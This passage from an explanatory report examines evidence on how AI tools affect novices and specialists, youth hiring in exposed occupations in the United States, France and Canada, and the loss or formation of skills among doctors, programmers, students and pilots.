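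Records of how employers use the tools would be more informative. If Ide and Talamàs are right, pay within an occupation should become more equal where AI only answers questions and less equal where it completes tasks. If Autor and Thompson are right, pay and employment should move in opposite directions, and which one rises should depend on the tasks AI takes. When an occupation shrinks, the qualifications of new hires would help distinguish their explanation from the one in which employers run out of work to give people. If the occupation shrank because it became more expert, new hires should be better trained than before.

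An experiment could directly measure how much expertise checking requires. Researchers could plant errors in AI drafts and give the same drafts to novices, experienced workers and leading specialists. If novices caught nearly as many errors as specialists, then by Autor and Thompson's logic, more people would enter the occupation and pay would fall. If only specialists caught them, the barrier to entry would remain, and novices would gain less from AI's advice than Ide and Talamàs predict. Biro's simulation with patient messages used planted errors in AI drafts, but tested only physicians.

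Testing the argument about juniors would take longer. An employer could randomly assign some trainees to do routine work by hand and others to review AI's versions of it, then give both groups the same faulty drafts to check two years later. If the reviewers did as well as the others, trainees could learn to check work by reviewing it, and the main reason Catalini's model predicts a shrinking supply of checkers would no longer hold.

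## Evidence on novices, specialists and training

Workplace studies, payroll records and skills tests partly settle the questions on which the economic models differ. Novices gained most when they could safely follow an AI tool's suggestions. But employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and some evidence suggests that people who rely on AI learn less or lose skills they had.

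### Customer support agents and accountants

The best-known evidence that AI helps novices comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who gave technical support by chat. Their company introduced a tool that used an early language model to suggest replies during each chat, and agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average.

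Most of that gain went to newer and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The explanation, as summarized in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), is that the tool spread the practices of more capable agents to the rest. The paper also reports a customer service experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that found signs that AI can disrupt top agents' workflows.

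A novice support agent doesn't need much judgment to use an AI tool safely, because the customer will often say within minutes if a suggested fix doesn't work. An accountant who puts a payment in the wrong category may not find out until an audit, if ever.

Among accountants, the more experienced gained more from AI. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and examined hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who had adopted AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who hadn't, but they may already have been more productive. Almost all the survey respondents also used one company's software, as *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out.

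The software showed how confident it was in its answers. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, senior accountants stepped in when that confidence dropped, whereas juniors were more likely to accept answers even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. Flags show juniors which answers to check, but a junior who doesn't know the right category can't correct a wrong one.

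### Why either group can gain more

These results are compatible. Suppose a novice does a task correctly 50% of the time alone and accepts everything an AI tool produces. A specialist does it correctly 70% of the time alone, catches three quarters of the tool's errors, and redoes those tasks by hand with the same 70% success rate.

| Tool is right | Novice with the tool | Specialist with the tool |
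|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% (gains 30 points) | 90.5% (gains 20.5 points) |
| 60% of the time | 60% (gains 10 points) | 81% (gains 11 points) |
| 40% of the time | 40% (loses 10 points) | 71.5% (gains 1.5 points) |

The novice gains more from a good tool because the novice has more room to improve, but only the specialist gains from a poor one, because only the specialist can tell which answers to reject. The example favors the specialist by assuming that specialists never reject a right answer and do as well on the tasks the tool gets wrong as on any others.

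Most of the field evidence fits this pattern. The health workers in Nigeria, who followed good and bad advice about equally often, barely improved their plans. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, novices reached verified success about half as often as more knowledgeable users, though nobody measured how either group would have done without AI. Ide and Talamàs's prediction that advice helps the least knowledgeable most should therefore hold where the tool is nearly always right or where its errors quickly become obvious. As tools improve, they will be nearly always right on more kinds of work, but a novice who accepts everything will still pass on every error the tool makes.

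### Young workers in the United States

Novices can benefit from a tool at work only if they are hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tracked employment using records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over the tasks.

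Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed groups. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the data show no sign of mass job losses.

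The gap comes from hiring, not from young workers losing their jobs at a higher rate. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, became less common at both ends of the exposure scale, and they fell at least as much at the exposed end.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the other things that changed in the same years. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth for the same age group, using firms observed since 2018.

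| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, but they most affected occupations such as construction, which have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

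Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt hiring in graduate jobs with or without AI. Alternatively, AI may compete with graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

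A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap like this. When firms neither hire nor fire, new entrants suffer most, and more people enter the exposed occupations at 22 or later, after college. But the gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had returned them to their earlier position by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came afterward.

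The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole, because the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in the government's American Community Survey. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, and the survey comparison ends before the most recent year and a half, when the gap in the payroll data grew.

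### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work is the rival explanation with the most data behind it. Experienced staff can't easily train a beginner they never meet, so firms that let people work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the study found that the link between AI and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work.

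In the payroll data, the same kind of adjustment removes only a small part of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the two studies disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified people by the seniority of their role, whereas the payroll study classified them by age. Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate as explanations because the work people can do from a laptop is largely the work a language model can do.

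### France and Canada

The French evidence looks similar at first. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, these hires fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. The fall in exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

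But fewer young people were leaving, too. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers and used to hire and lose 300 a year. If hiring falls by 28% and departures fall by 23%, it hires 216 and loses 231, so it shrinks by only 15 people, or 1.5%, that year. This helps explain how hiring can drop so far while Bergeaud and colleagues find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

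The direction of causation is also uncertain. Firms may need fewer recruits because fewer people quit, or people may stay because they see fewer openings elsewhere. Either way, first jobs are harder to find. Remote work further complicates the French figures, since Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs done remotely are also easier to automate. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

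A Statistics Canada study, by contrast, found little evidence that AI is behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs that AI can do little of, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That points to a cause that affects all kinds of jobs, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI. In France, hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations, but by much less than in the more exposed ones.

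Another Canadian study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that total employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, but it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree. If AI were the main cause, graduates should have done worse, since they hold more of the exposed jobs. Trade tensions with the United States and rapid population changes could have contributed.

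Hiring of young people has probably fallen further in occupations exposed to AI than in other occupations in the United States and France. AI is a plausible cause of some of the difference, but how much is unknown. None of the three countries shows a large loss of jobs overall.

### What the hiring data say about the models

The clearest clue for choosing between the models is how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from collaboration, where the user works through it with Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less for each standard deviation of automation in an occupation. Collaborative use was not associated with slower employment growth for this age group, and it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

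This resembles the contrast in Ide and Talamàs's model between AI that does the work and AI that only advises. The match is approximate, because the usage data describe Claude's users rather than the employers in the payroll sample, and the model predicts changes in pay, not employment.

Base salaries have followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although Autor and Thompson's model implies that pay should rise in an occupation that shrinks because AI took its easy tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may be canceling out or that salaries are slow to adjust. They also couldn't observe bonuses or company shares, which matter most in the exposed, well-paid jobs. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure either. It would probably be higher in exposed occupations if firms were now hiring fewer but more knowledgeable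 juniors to check AI's work, as Xu and colleagues predict.

### Skills after working with AI

People who do get hired may learn less if AI does the work they would have learned from, and experts may get out of practice. MIT Sloan, the business school where Xie works, says the accounting study leaves open how organizations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

The most direct evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth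 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could be responsible. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software on, detection in the second period was 25.3%, lower than it had been without the software a few months earlier. A change in workload or in the mix of patients would explain both figures more simply than a loss of skill so large that the software couldn't make up for it. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands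 of examinations to lose a skill, although they could have fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to flag something.

In a randomized experiment on learning a new skill, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on what they had just done. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the rest, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's code.

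How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it for explanations, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged less than 40%. But people chose their own approach, so the first group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The quiz also came right after a short task, and some of the difference could disappear with a few weeks of practice.

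AI can also leave people with more skill. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when the customer support tool broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Penda's clinical officers in Kenya also seem to have learned from their alerts. In both cases, people kept doing the job themselves and saw the AI's suggestion next to their own attempt or the customer's response, whereas the programmers who delegated had no attempt of their own to compare with the AI's work.

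### Practice without the tool

Bastani and colleagues tested whether a tool's design can protect learning in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students who had no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

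Aviation has more experience with unaided practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If these results carry over to other work, practice should concentrate on diagnosis, because that skill fades and reviewers need it.

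It is unclear how much unaided practice would be enough, so a firm that had its juniors draft one contract in ten by hand would be guessing at the number. Doctors at the Polish centers still did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without the software. If the drop in detection was a loss of skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

None of these studies measures how well future reviewers will catch an AI's errors. The Polish study measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which helps them notice what the software missed, but it didn't test whether they could dismiss false alarms. The programmers answered questions about a library that was new to them, not about a plausible mistake in a long program. The support agents' speed during an outage shows that they had learned to answer customers, but not whether they could spot a bad suggestion. Catch rates matter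 most for people now starting their careers with AI. They will review the work of later models, whose errors will probably be rarer and harder to see.
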